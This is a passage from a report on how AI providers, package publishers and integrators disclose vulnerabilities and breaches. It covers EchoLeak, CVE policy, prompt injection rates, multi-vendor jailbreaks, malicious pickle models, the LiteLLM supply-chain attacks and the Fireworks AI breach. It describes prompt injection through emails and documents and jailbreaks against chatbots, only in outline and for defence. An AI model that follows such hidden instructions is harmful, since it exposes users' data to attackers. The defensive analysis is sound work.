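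Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and that "no customer action is required". The public record contains little else that customers can use. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of that record, has a one-sentence description and Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It has only a dash in the field for the affected version and doesn't state when customers were exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, which is reassuring, but cautious customers would also want to know how far back Microsoft had searched and what to look for in their own logs.

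Customers might have acted on an earlier warning. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, Microsoft offers settings that stop Copilot from processing external emails or emails with certain sensitivity labels, though they make Copilot less useful. A law firm might have accepted that for a few months. Even without such settings, it could have switched Copilot off for staff who handle confidential cases.

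A few years earlier, EchoLeak might not have received a CVE. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act. Critics complained that this left customers uninformed. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers* quotes Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, who accused Microsoft of silently patching a flaw in its Azure cloud and playing down the risk.

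Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to do anything. It added a column to its security guide to show whether customers need to act. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

These promises cover only critical flaws. The CVE rules recommend disclosing harmful flaws but don't require it, so a provider can still fix a flaw in a hosted model or its tools and tell nobody. But if someone else has made the flaw public and the provider refuses to assign a CVE number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the CVE organisation above it must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, have another organisation assign one.

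Customers may still need to act after a provider fixes a hosted service. In June 2026, Google disclosed a flaw in Firebase Studio, a tool for building apps, that had let users download other customers' source code. Google wrote that no action was required because it had repaired the service, but added that customers who had stored access keys there "may choose to rotate these keys", meaning replace them. For integrators, replacing the keys should have been the main instruction, because Google's repair could prevent new downloads but any key that someone had already copied would keep working until its owner replaced it.

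### Safeguards for weaknesses in model behaviour

Because no provider can fully prevent prompt injection, an advisory about this kind of weakness has to explain how customers can limit the damage.

The CVE system does not suit these cases well. Its rules advise against classing a bypass of an inherently imperfect defence as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A phrase that gets past a prompt filter would therefore not normally get a CVE.

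NVIDIA argues that a CVE for a model itself is normally a mistake, because the vulnerabilities are usually in the frameworks and applications that use it. An AI working group within the CVE Program, which Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates to August 2024, has taken a similar view. In 2025 it presented the CVE Board with a draft guide on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

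This approach suits the shop's chatbot. The shop can use the model safely enough if its order lookup checks who is asking, so the missing check is a flaw in the shop's product. The CVE rules support this reading, because when a component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE. If there is no secure way to use the component, one CVE covers all the products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a related catalogue, lists types of weakness instead of individual flaws. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the CWE entry on prompt injection, also traces the problem to applications that don't separate trusted from untrusted input.

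But suppose a new model follows injected instructions twice as often as the one it replaces. Thousands of products become less safe at once, although none of them has a new bug. No CVE would tell their developers, and only the provider is likely to have measured the difference. It could send a notice like this:

> In our tests, this model followed instructions hidden in web pages and documents in 8% of attempts, compared with 4% for the previous version. We are working to reduce this but do not expect to eliminate it. If your product reads text written by outsiders, we recommend requiring a person's approval before the model sends messages, makes payments or changes records. We also recommend giving the model access only to the current user's data. These steps limit the harm but will not stop the model from following hidden instructions.

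Without the last sentence, customers may think the safeguards fix the vulnerability. The notice also gives them a reason to repeat their own security tests. Anthropic already applies similar safeguards in Claude Code, which asks for approval before sensitive operations and can run commands in an isolated environment. An integrator that builds an agent on the same model has to supply its own safeguards.

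### Flaws that affect several providers

A technique that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher may have to report it to several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to every company affected. The paper used "flaw" broadly to include unsafe behaviour as well as security holes.

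The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University already does some of this work. It has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities for decades and also accepts reports about AI systems. In April 2025, it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked against chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The note gave integrators a single public reference for the problem, which no one provider could have announced on behalf of the others.

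Other parts of the proposal partly exist. Piao and colleagues found that the bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd had added categories for AI flaws. They also found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI promised legal protection, compared with 18% of the others. The US government's AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*. SecurityBrief reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, can now assign CVEs, though at first only for its own tools. It also reports that a related foundation is organising work on coordinating the handling of vulnerabilities in AI agents.

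The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for leading AI companies whose models find vulnerabilities in large numbers. These companies must notify suppliers before publishing and, where feasible, propose a fix or another way to reduce the risk. The pilot should improve reports about ordinary software, but it doesn't create the shared centre that Longpre and colleagues wanted for flaws in the models themselves.

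### The dispute over early warning

A warning about an unfixed flaw also reaches attackers, which is the main reason for coordinated disclosure. But AI has made it harder to keep a flaw secret.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) questioned whether it still makes sense to handle vulnerability reports privately. Stanley coordinates these reports for large open-source projects, which were receiving a large number of them from researchers using language models. Stanley reasoned that if one person's model can find a flaw, other people's models probably can too. The projects already kept reports private for at most 90 days, but Stanley wrote the next day that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

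Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, agreed in a reply that developers should treat flaws found with language models as already public. Independent groups were reporting the same flaws to Red Hat while the flaws were still supposed to be secret. Coopersmith (2026), of Oracle, listed maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet name servers who seemed to agree.

Bagnall (2026) supplied evidence for both sides. Perhaps a third of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are reported more than once. But language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack. Bagnall saw this as a reason to keep coordinating fixes. Secrecy now protects customers for less time than it used to, and publishing without a fix puts them in more danger. Both changes are reasons to fix vulnerabilities faster, but they don't show whether providers should warn customers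 before a fix is ready.

These are developers' impressions of open-source software, whose code anyone can search. Outsiders can't read the code of a hosted service, so they may rediscover fewer of its flaws. This is less true of weaknesses in a model's behaviour, which anyone with an account can look for. A provider can also repair a hosted service without publishing a patch, so attackers learn less from the repair. The provider can therefore more easily defend staying silent about a hosted flaw that it can fix in a few days.

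Waiting for a fix before warning customers is much harder to defend when the repair takes five months. Customers can't limit the damage from a flaw they haven't heard of, and the researcher who reported it may not have been the first to find it. Whether to warn them early depends on whether they can do something useful. If the only remedy is a change on the provider's servers, an early warning just worries customers and gives attackers a hint. If customers can switch off a feature or withdraw its access to sensitive data, the warning may be worth the risk.

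Microsoft could have responded to EchoLeak by advising customers to keep Copilot away from external email, without describing the attack. The advice would have told attackers roughly where to look, but hostile text in emails was already an obvious thing to try against an assistant that reads them. The warning would therefore probably have helped the most exposed customers more than it helped attackers. A provider could reasonably disagree in the first weeks, when it expected a quick fix. The case for a warning was stronger by May, when Microsoft found further problems after its first attempted fix.

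Once attackers are using a flaw, the provider has little left to keep secret. It should warn customers at once, as EU law may require, even if it can only tell them which feature to turn off.

### Private notice in stages or publication to everyone

A provider that decides to warn customers before a fix is ready can tell a few of them first. It needs to tell hosting platforms before anyone else, because some run their own copies of the provider's software. In September 2025, Anthropic marked its degraded-answers incident as resolved while it was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock. If the bug had been a security hole, a detailed announcement that day would have exposed Bedrock's customers.

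The provider would next warn customers who face serious harm and can act on the warning, such as a hospital whose agent can change patient records. It would publish the advisory for everyone once the fix was in place.

A private warning is more likely to leak as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. A provider that emails all its customers should therefore assume that attackers will see the email, and leave out how the attack works.

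Staged notice also favours large customers, which are more likely to have a named security contact and a contract that promises early warning. A small company may be just as exposed but hear weeks later. A provider can reduce this unfairness by choosing whom to warn first based on how customers use the affected feature, which it can often see in its own records, and by keeping the private stage to a few days.

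Publishing an advisory to everyone at once is simpler and avoids favouritism. It works best for a flaw in a hosted model or tool that the provider has already fixed on every platform, and for installed software if the advisory appears with the update. For installed software, a private warning before the update helps only customers who can disable the tool, and delaying the advisory after the update, as Google did for 66 days, helps attackers who study the new code.

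The CVE rules allow both methods. A supplier's advisory must be open to everyone without a login, but the supplier may give more details to a restricted group. After publicly disclosing a CVE, the supplier should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

### What to put in the advisory

A CVE record must name an affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause and link to a public reference. When the product is a hosted service, an integrator may learn little from these items, as the EchoLeak record shows. At the CVE Program's forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first.

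That decision is getting harder as the number of CVEs grows. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a count of 174 new CVEs a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. An integrator may give each advisory only a minute, so the required action belongs at the top. Readers also can't assume that every CVE requires them to act. Microsoft's *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* describes a CVE as a sign that customers need to act, but this is no longer always true because Microsoft now also issues CVEs for flaws it fixes itself.

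The table shows the fields an integrator needs, filled in for an imaginary flaw in which, for 12 days, a provider's hosted file-search tool let some customers read files that others had uploaded.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Required action | Replace any access keys contained in files you uploaded before 22 February. You do not need to install anything. |
| Who is affected | Customers who used file search through the provider's own API. Customers of hosting platforms are not affected. |
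| Versions or period | 10 to 21 February 2027 |
| Possible harm | Another customer could read the names and contents of your files. |
| Cause | The search service did not check who owned a file. |
| Severity and conditions | High. An attacker needed a paid account but no action by the victim. |
| Evidence of misuse | We searched our logs for the whole period and found only the researcher's tests. |
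| How to check | Your activity log lists every search of your files. Look for accounts you do not recognise. |
| State of the fix | Complete in all regions on 21 February |
| Temporary safeguard | If you cannot replace a key today, disable it. |
| Identifier and history | CVE number, date of publication and a dated list of corrections |
| Contact and next update | A monitored security address, and the date of the next update or a statement that none is planned |

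For installed software, the third field would list the affected versions and the first fixed version. For a weakness in a model's behaviour, it would list the exact model names, and the field on the fix would state how much risk remains. The provider should also offer these fields in machine-readable form, with separate entries for "customer must act" and "hosted service". Google's mislabelled Vertex AI bulletin shows why integrators should filter on the "customer must act" entry.

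## Warning users of open-weight models and AI software packages

Publishers of open-weight models and free software packages have no complete list of the people who hold copies. Other developers may also have fine-tuned an open-weight model and published the result under a new name, possibly without saying which model they started from.

Some publishers collect a partial customer list. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, lets publishers require a username and email address before someone downloads a model. But an integrator that uses a fine-tuned version, or a copy somebody else uploaded, won't be on that list.

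### Flagged models in published code

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how far models with known security problems had spread. The researchers took their list from Insights DB, where the security company Protect AI records the results of its automatic scans of Hugging Face. In January 2026 it contained 16,977 flagged models. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned versions and apps that referred to the models.

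| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages from those projects | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, downloaded 22,963 times |
| Apps hosted by Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

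In this study, "vulnerable" mainly means that loading a model could run hostile code. It doesn't cover how easily a model can be jailbroken or whether it follows injected instructions. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data, so opening the file may run an attacker's code. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of them. Insights DB also flags models that contain unsafe operations or hidden changes to their structure. The researchers compared the flaws of 289 models with the code that used them. Of these models, 237 had unsafe files, 59 had unsafe operations and none had a hidden backdoor.

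A flag doesn't prove that anyone meant harm, either. Some flags probably mark a risky format rather than an attack. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software, and the one with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an image model from the company Ultralytics.

To see how developers used the models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. They found four patterns:

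- **Direct use.** The code gives the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it.
- **Local propagation.** The code first stores the name in a variable and loads the model a few lines later.
- **Method propagation.** The name passes through a function that the developer wrote, which does the loading out of sight.
- **Condition-guarded use.** The code loads the model only if some condition holds, for example if there is no saved copy.

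The first two were by far the most common. A text search finds the model's name in all four, but only direct use shows at a glance how the code loads the model and whether a safeguard is on.

None of the patterns included a check that the file was the one the developer expected. The conditions in the fourth pattern determined which model to load but did not test whether it was safe. The researchers then identified 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the model's flaw. In 533 of these, the flaw was an unsafe file. Developers used functions with no safeguard in 272 of the 533, and in the other 261 they left an available safeguard unset or switched it off. In 48 places, they explicitly allowed the model's repository to run its own code on their computer.

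The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger, because the safeguard can be on even if a project doesn't set it. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks, has blocked most code in pickle files by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. A project that uses a recent version and leaves the setting alone may be safe.

The researchers read the code without running it, so they can't say how many projects load these models, and they found no evidence of attacks through them. Activepieces, an automation tool that ships in container images, is one project that refers to a flagged model. That reference is in TypeScript code, which doesn't normally open pickle files, so the tool probably sends text to Hugging Face for analysis and never loads the model itself. On the other hand, the study misses private code and model names that a program assembles as it runs. It also can't show that developers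 ignored a warning, since many may have chosen a model before Protect AI flagged it and never looked at its page again.

### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

Warnings about software packages work better, though an attacker can still do a lot of damage before a warning appears. LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a company's software call more than 100 models through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Twice in 2026, attackers published versions of it that stole passwords and access keys.

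The first attack began on 24 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. The attackers used a stolen key to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. At least one user confirmed the attack with the help of Claude, which found the hostile file in a fresh download and suggested writing to PyPI's security address (Willison, 2026). PyPI received 13 reports and quarantined the package to stop new downloads, but by then people had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The formal advisory, PYSEC-2026-2, came out that afternoon, and Schaumann (2026) copied it to a security mailing list the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

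The second attack, on 21 October, used a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM had recognised that it had to cancel the key but did not do so, and the attacker used it to take over the release process. This time, a researcher at the security company Upwind warned of the attack.

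| Step | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious release appears (UTC) | 10:39 | 11:39 |
| First report | 1 hour 19 minutes later | 27 minutes later |
| PyPI stops downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes after release | 1 hour 44 minutes after release |
| Public warning | Advisory at 16:15 | Notice from LiteLLM the same day |
| Safe version to return to | 1.82.6 | 1.106.2 |

Users could immediately go back to an older version, but in March they waited six days for a new clean one while LiteLLM rebuilt its release process.

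LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March attack has most of what a user needs. It lists the affected versions, explains who is safe and why, and tells everyone else to replace every password and key on the affected computer. Its times are less reliable. LiteLLM wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI, which runs the repository and is more likely to be right, measured two and a half hours. LiteLLM sensibly told users to check anything installed up to 16:00 UTC, but the user-contributed scripts it offered for this stop at 12:44 unless the reader changes them. By PyPI's figure, the malicious versions stayed up until about 13:11, so a company that changed the date in the scripts but not the time could have missed an infected installation.

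The notice was also hard to act on for people who didn't know they had LiteLLM. Many agent frameworks install it automatically, and their users would have had no reason to read LiteLLM's blog.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) were safe in March but not necessarily in October. The March image was clean because LiteLLM had set an exact version for every component in it. In October the attacker also published malicious images, and names such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them until 14:20 UTC. These names are aliases and have the same weakness as model aliases. An integrator that had requested an exact older version would have been unaffected.

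PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations use whatever version is newest. It recommends using a lock file, which records each package's exact version and checksum, and waiting about three days before installing a new release. Waiting would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and the November attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a free package for building AI agents. PyPI had quarantined both malicious versions of Agent Framework by the next day. But a delay also holds back urgent fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that finds security updates and lets them through.

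Removing a malicious package doesn't undo the theft of credentials. The Microsoft case is especially hard to remedy because the malicious code also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud. The security company SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), warned that replacing stored passwords doesn't cover those tokens. A notice with only the instruction to update and change passwords would have left some users exposed.

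### Records that replace a customer list

Since the publisher doesn't know who the users are, the users' own software has to find the warning. Much of this already works for packages. The advisory names the package and the affected versions in a machine-readable form, and a tool such as pip-audit compares it with the packages a company has installed and reports any matches.

Open-weight models lack several of the things needed to warn users automatically. Hugging Face shows scan results beside a model's files, where a new user may see them, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mechanism that warns a developer whose program loads a flagged model. Automatic warnings would require someone to keep the following records.

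A model's name on Hugging Face doesn't identify a specific version, because the publisher can replace the files behind it. Each version has its own code, called a commit hash, which developers can use to request that exact version. The record of a fine-tuned model should give the name and commit hash of its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. Hugging Face has a "base_model" tag for the parent's name, but publishers can leave it out, and there is no place for the parent's version.

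An **AI bill of materials** is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for listing software and can now also describe models, including which other models each one was derived from. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep such a list of at least the components their products use directly. The requirement doesn't mention AI models, and manufacturers won't have to publish the list.

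A product can contain a flawed component without being affected by the flaw. Suppliers can report this in a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), marking the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for each flaw. They must give a reason if they mark it "not affected", and should explain what to do if they mark it "affected".

LiteLLM published the same information in prose after attackers released a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May. Its *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. A VEX statement would have listed LiteLLM as "not affected", with the reason "component not present", and a customer's software could have closed the alert automatically.

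Suppliers can deliver warnings in CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework), a format for complete advisories that can include VEX statements. They publish the CSAF files at a standard location on their websites, where customers' programs can collect them every day.

These tools are much less mature for models than for software. Nguyen and colleagues consider AI bills of materials to be at an early stage as security records, and recommend adding machine-readable vulnerability records for models. A bill of materials is of little use for finding flaws unless someone publishes warnings that can be matched against it.

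### A flaw traced from a base model to a product

One flagged model in the study, distilbert-student, classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and developers have published 24 fine-tuned versions. A software company could build one of those versions into a tool that sorts product reviews and sell the tool to the online shop.

Each step in passing on a warning depends on a different record. For example, Protect AI flags a file in distilbert-student. The supplier's nightly program searches the tool's bill of materials, finds the fine-tuned model and looks up its parent. The parent is the model named in the warning, so an engineer checks which file the tool opens. If it is a pickle file that can run code, the supplier issues a statement that marks the tool as affected and tells customers which update to install. The shop's own program reads that statement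 the next morning.

| Connection | Record it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw to base model | A warning with the model's name, version and file | Nobody can tell whether a particular copy is affected |
| Base model to fine-tuned model | A model record that names the parent and its version | The supplier's search stops at the fine-tuned model, which may have no warning of its own |
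| Fine-tuned model to tool | The supplier's AI bill of materials | The supplier doesn't connect the warning with its product |
| Tool to shop | A VEX statement | The shop hears nothing, or can't tell whether the flaw matters |

The second connection is probably the weakest. Nguyen and colleagues could find fine-tuned versions only through the parent tags, so they would have missed any published without one. Scanning every fine-tuned model separately would help, but scanners hadn't checked most of the 24. Only four of these had moved to Safetensors.

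Even after a complete trace, someone has to judge whether the fine-tuned model inherits the flaw. Fine-tuning normally saves a new file, so code hidden in the parent's file wouldn't usually be copied, though it would have run on the fine-tuner's computer. A weakness in the model's behaviour, however, is in the weights and can survive further training. A warning should therefore specify the kind of flaw, because otherwise the supplier may replace a model that didn't inherit it or keep one that did.

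### Publishers, repositories or integrators

One argument for making publishers responsible is that they can explain a flaw once for everybody. The publisher may also be the only one that has tested for weaknesses in a model's behaviour, which file scanners don't look for. But many publishers are volunteers or students who have moved on to other work, and a publisher that uploaded hostile code on purpose won't warn anyone. A strict duty could also lead honest volunteers to stop sharing their work. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this problem by giving lighter duties to organisations that support free software without selling it, and by exempting them from its fines.

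Publishers with paying customers can also give notice in stages. LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry first and publishes the fixes and advisories later. Users without access to the registry stay exposed until then.

Repositories can act faster and for more people. PyPI stopped the spread of LiteLLM's malicious versions without needing a customer list. For models, Nguyen and colleagues propose a warning or an approval step in the few functions that many frameworks use to download files from Hugging Face. This would reach developers who never look at a model's page.

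One objection is that scanners make mistakes. If Hugging Face had blocked every model on the list, it would have broken the automated tests of hundreds of projects that use its own harmless test model. A warning that developers can override would do less damage, though some would learn to ignore it. Repositories also have a lot of work to do, as developers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day. Even then, a repository can't recall a copy that is already on someone's server.

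Only the integrator knows whether its product opens the dangerous file and what data an attacker could then reach. Sometimes the integrator also has to fix the problem. In April 2026, OX Security published an advisory about Anthropic's MCP SDK, a kit for connecting models to tools. Part of the kit runs any command it receives, and LiteLLM, which uses the kit, had to restrict the commands in its own product. But if everything were left to integrators, thousands of companies would each have to discover the same problem, and the study gives little reason to think they would.

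For hostile files, the stronger case is for making repositories responsible for delivering the warning, because they control the one place that most users pass through. Publishers that earn money from a model or package could reasonably be required to supply the facts, including which versions are affected and any weakness in behaviour they know of. Integrators would still need a bill of materials to act on the warning or the facts. As well as warning new users, repositories could email people who were logged in when they downloaded a flagged version, which would reach many of the users whom the publisher can't identify.

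## Passing a security incident down the chain

A provider that learns of a vulnerability can sometimes fix it before telling customers. Waiting is riskier after a break-in, because the intruder may already hold keys to the customers' own systems. The company that has to replace those keys may be several contracts away from the one that noticed the theft.

The best-documented recent case involves Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026. Three of its customers then had to send warnings of their own: the ride-hailing company Uber, the workplace software company Notion and the coding tool company Cursor.

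### The two intrusions at Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, the passwords and keys that its staff and software use. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) uses the companies' statements and Uber's filings with US states to reconstruct what followed. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). In it, Fireworks wrote that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included access keys that customers had stored there. At that point Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or requests.

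On 23 October, another company that hosted Fireworks' research machines was broken into. The next day, an intruder used that company to get into Fireworks' development machines and reached more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this the same day. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who spoke of tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

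Fireworks published a much longer list of losses on 9 November. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that outside investigators blamed a known criminal group, which had taken account and billing information and secrets such as access keys. The intruders also accessed datasets and unfinished models for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks connected the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals sell stolen access to language models and the victim has to pay for the usage.

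The intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off. Notion lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant.

Cursor's losses spread furthest. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the intruder obtained a key the company had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of those records contained other people's keys, which the intruder used to get into some of the tools Cursor's staff use and steal a credential there. On 29 October, the intruder used that credential to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's add-on store. Anthropic had not published the copy, and the attack did not depend on any flaw in its product.

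All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind them.

### How long each warning took

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks finds the misuse, then warns Uber | 6 to 9 October | 3 days |
| Uber gets the warning, then files notices with US states | 9 October to 10 November | 32 days |
| Intruder enters the development machines, then Fireworks warns Notion | 24 October to 2 November | 9 days |
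| Fireworks warns Notion, then adds that customer data may be involved | 2 to 6 November | 4 days |
| Fireworks raises that possibility, then confirms which data | 6 to 8 November | 2 days |
| Notion gets the confirmation, then contacts its customers | 8 to 9 November | 1 day |
| Notion contacts its customers, then reports exposed keys | 9 to 17 November at the latest | Up to 8 days |
| Fireworks warns Cursor | Unknown | Unknown |

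The three days before Uber learned of the misuse may have mattered more than any of the longer delays. Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, and the intruder read Uber's data the next day. Uber cut its connections on 9 October, the day it got the warning. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October and Uber had reacted as quickly, the intruder would probably have found the connection closed. Fireworks may not have known that day that Uber was at risk. Even under a contract that required notice within 48 hours of suspicion, Fireworks could have waited until 8 October, the day after the intruder read the data.

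Uber's own 32 days are harder to judge from outside, since it had to work out whose licences the files contained. On 13 November, Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) gave a partial count of about 7,870 people, from notices in three states. Days later, Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that Uber was notifying close to 150,000 drivers, about 19 times the earlier count. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, put the number above 149,000.

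The delay before Notion heard was at least nine days. Notion's advisory (2026) does not specify which intrusion exposed its data. If it was the one Fireworks discovered on 6 October, the delay was 27 days. Notion's customers heard seven days after Notion did. For six of those days, Fireworks was still establishing what the intruder had taken.

Cursor writes that its own monitoring systems detected the unauthorised activity and that it then deactivated Fireworks' key. It gives no date for the theft of the key or for any warning from Fireworks, so outsiders can't tell whether a prompt warning would have prevented the malicious extension, which appeared 20 days after Fireworks' first bulletin. By mid-November, Fireworks had also not explained how the intruder first got its internal credentials.

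### What each company should send

The same sequence of messages works at every link in the chain, whether a cloud host is writing to a provider or an integrator is writing to its customers. The times below are suggestions, not legal deadlines.

| Message | When to send it | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion | What happened, when it began, whether it is continuing, which accounts it may affect, what is unknown, and when the next update will come |
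| Containment advice | With the first notice | What to switch off and which keys to replace |
| Affected data | As soon as the sender has identified each recipient's share | The files themselves, or an exact list with dates |
| Correction | The day the sender finds the error | The old statement, the new one, and who is newly affected |
| Closing report | Within about a month of containment | The cause, a full timeline, which logs the sender searched, and what it could not establish |

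Cursor's *Security notice* on the malicious extension is a good first notice. Cursor dated it 29 October, the day it found the problem. The notice gives the hours the extension was available (2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time) and an upper limit of 5,000 affected users, describes what the malicious code did, and includes a command to check for it and scripts to remove it. Cursor also warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the code left behind other programs that kept running.

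A provider that knows much less than Cursor did can still write something useful:

> This morning we found that someone had used our staff credentials to open stored customer secrets. The intruder could have reached your account. We do not yet know whether they copied anything. Please disable every key you have given us or stored with us, and do not upload new ones until we confirm that our systems are secure. We have found no access to your datasets, but so far we have searched only the logs from 4 October onwards. We will write again by 08:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

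The sentence about the logs helps readers judge how far to trust the reassurance, because "no evidence" may mean that investigators looked everywhere and found nothing, or that they have barely started. Fireworks had no evidence of access to datasets when it wrote its first bulletin, but it had some a month later. On the day it published that bulletin, it also warned Uber, whose licence data the intruder had already read. The bulletin and the warning were compatible because Uber's data was in Uber's own environment, but a customer in Uber's position could easily have been too reassured by the bulletin.

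Containment advice should include anything the sender has switched off. 杨 reports that Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for training and for large batches of requests. An integrator's nightly batch job would have failed, and the integrator might have lost hours looking for the fault in its own code.

The affected data usually takes the longest to produce. Mixpanel, OpenAI's former web analytics supplier, became aware of an intruder on 9 November 2025 but did not give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days later, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel had already told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI does not say when. OpenAI published its account on 26 November.

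Corrections to an incident notice have to reach the people who relied on the original. In its first notice, Cursor named one bad version of the extension, 2.1.313, and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. In its update of 13 November, it named two, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. A developer with 2.1.312 who had read only the first notice might have skipped the check for two weeks, unless Cursor had written to them directly in the meantime, as it promised to do for everyone affected.

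OpenAI handled a correction well in one respect. Its original post described the people affected as users of its API. On 19 December, 23 days later, it added that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developers' site. It put the change at the top of the page, with the date and the old wording. It also said it had already notified those users along with the others, so the omission apparently affected only the public post.

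Cursor's November update comes closest to a closing report. It traces the intrusion from system to system, gives limits on how many people were affected, and describes what Cursor changed. It would be more useful to other Fireworks customers if it also gave dates for the first steps.

### What the receiver should do

Attackers can disguise their own messages as notices about a break-in. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the names and email addresses from Mixpanel to write convincing fake messages. A company that receives a notice should therefore avoid its links, open the provider's site separately and telephone the security contact named in the contract. The company can safely disable a key through the provider's usual dashboard before confirming the notice, because the worst result is a short outage.

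Uber cut the connection on the day it heard about the incident. Notion heard on the evening of 2 November and had disconnected its systems by the next morning. The receiver has to close access in both directions, because stopping its own requests to the provider does not disable credentials that let the provider into the receiver's systems. The intruder used such credentials to reach Uber's licence data.

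Cutting the connection can disrupt a company's own product. Notion switched off Insights, a feature that used Fireworks to classify customers' conversations, and stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks. Cursor moved all its model requests elsewhere and shut down more of its own services than the evidence required, which disrupted some features. An online shop that had already tested a second model could switch its chatbot over within the hour. A shop without a tested second model might keep the chatbot running but remove its access to orders, so that new conversations expose less.

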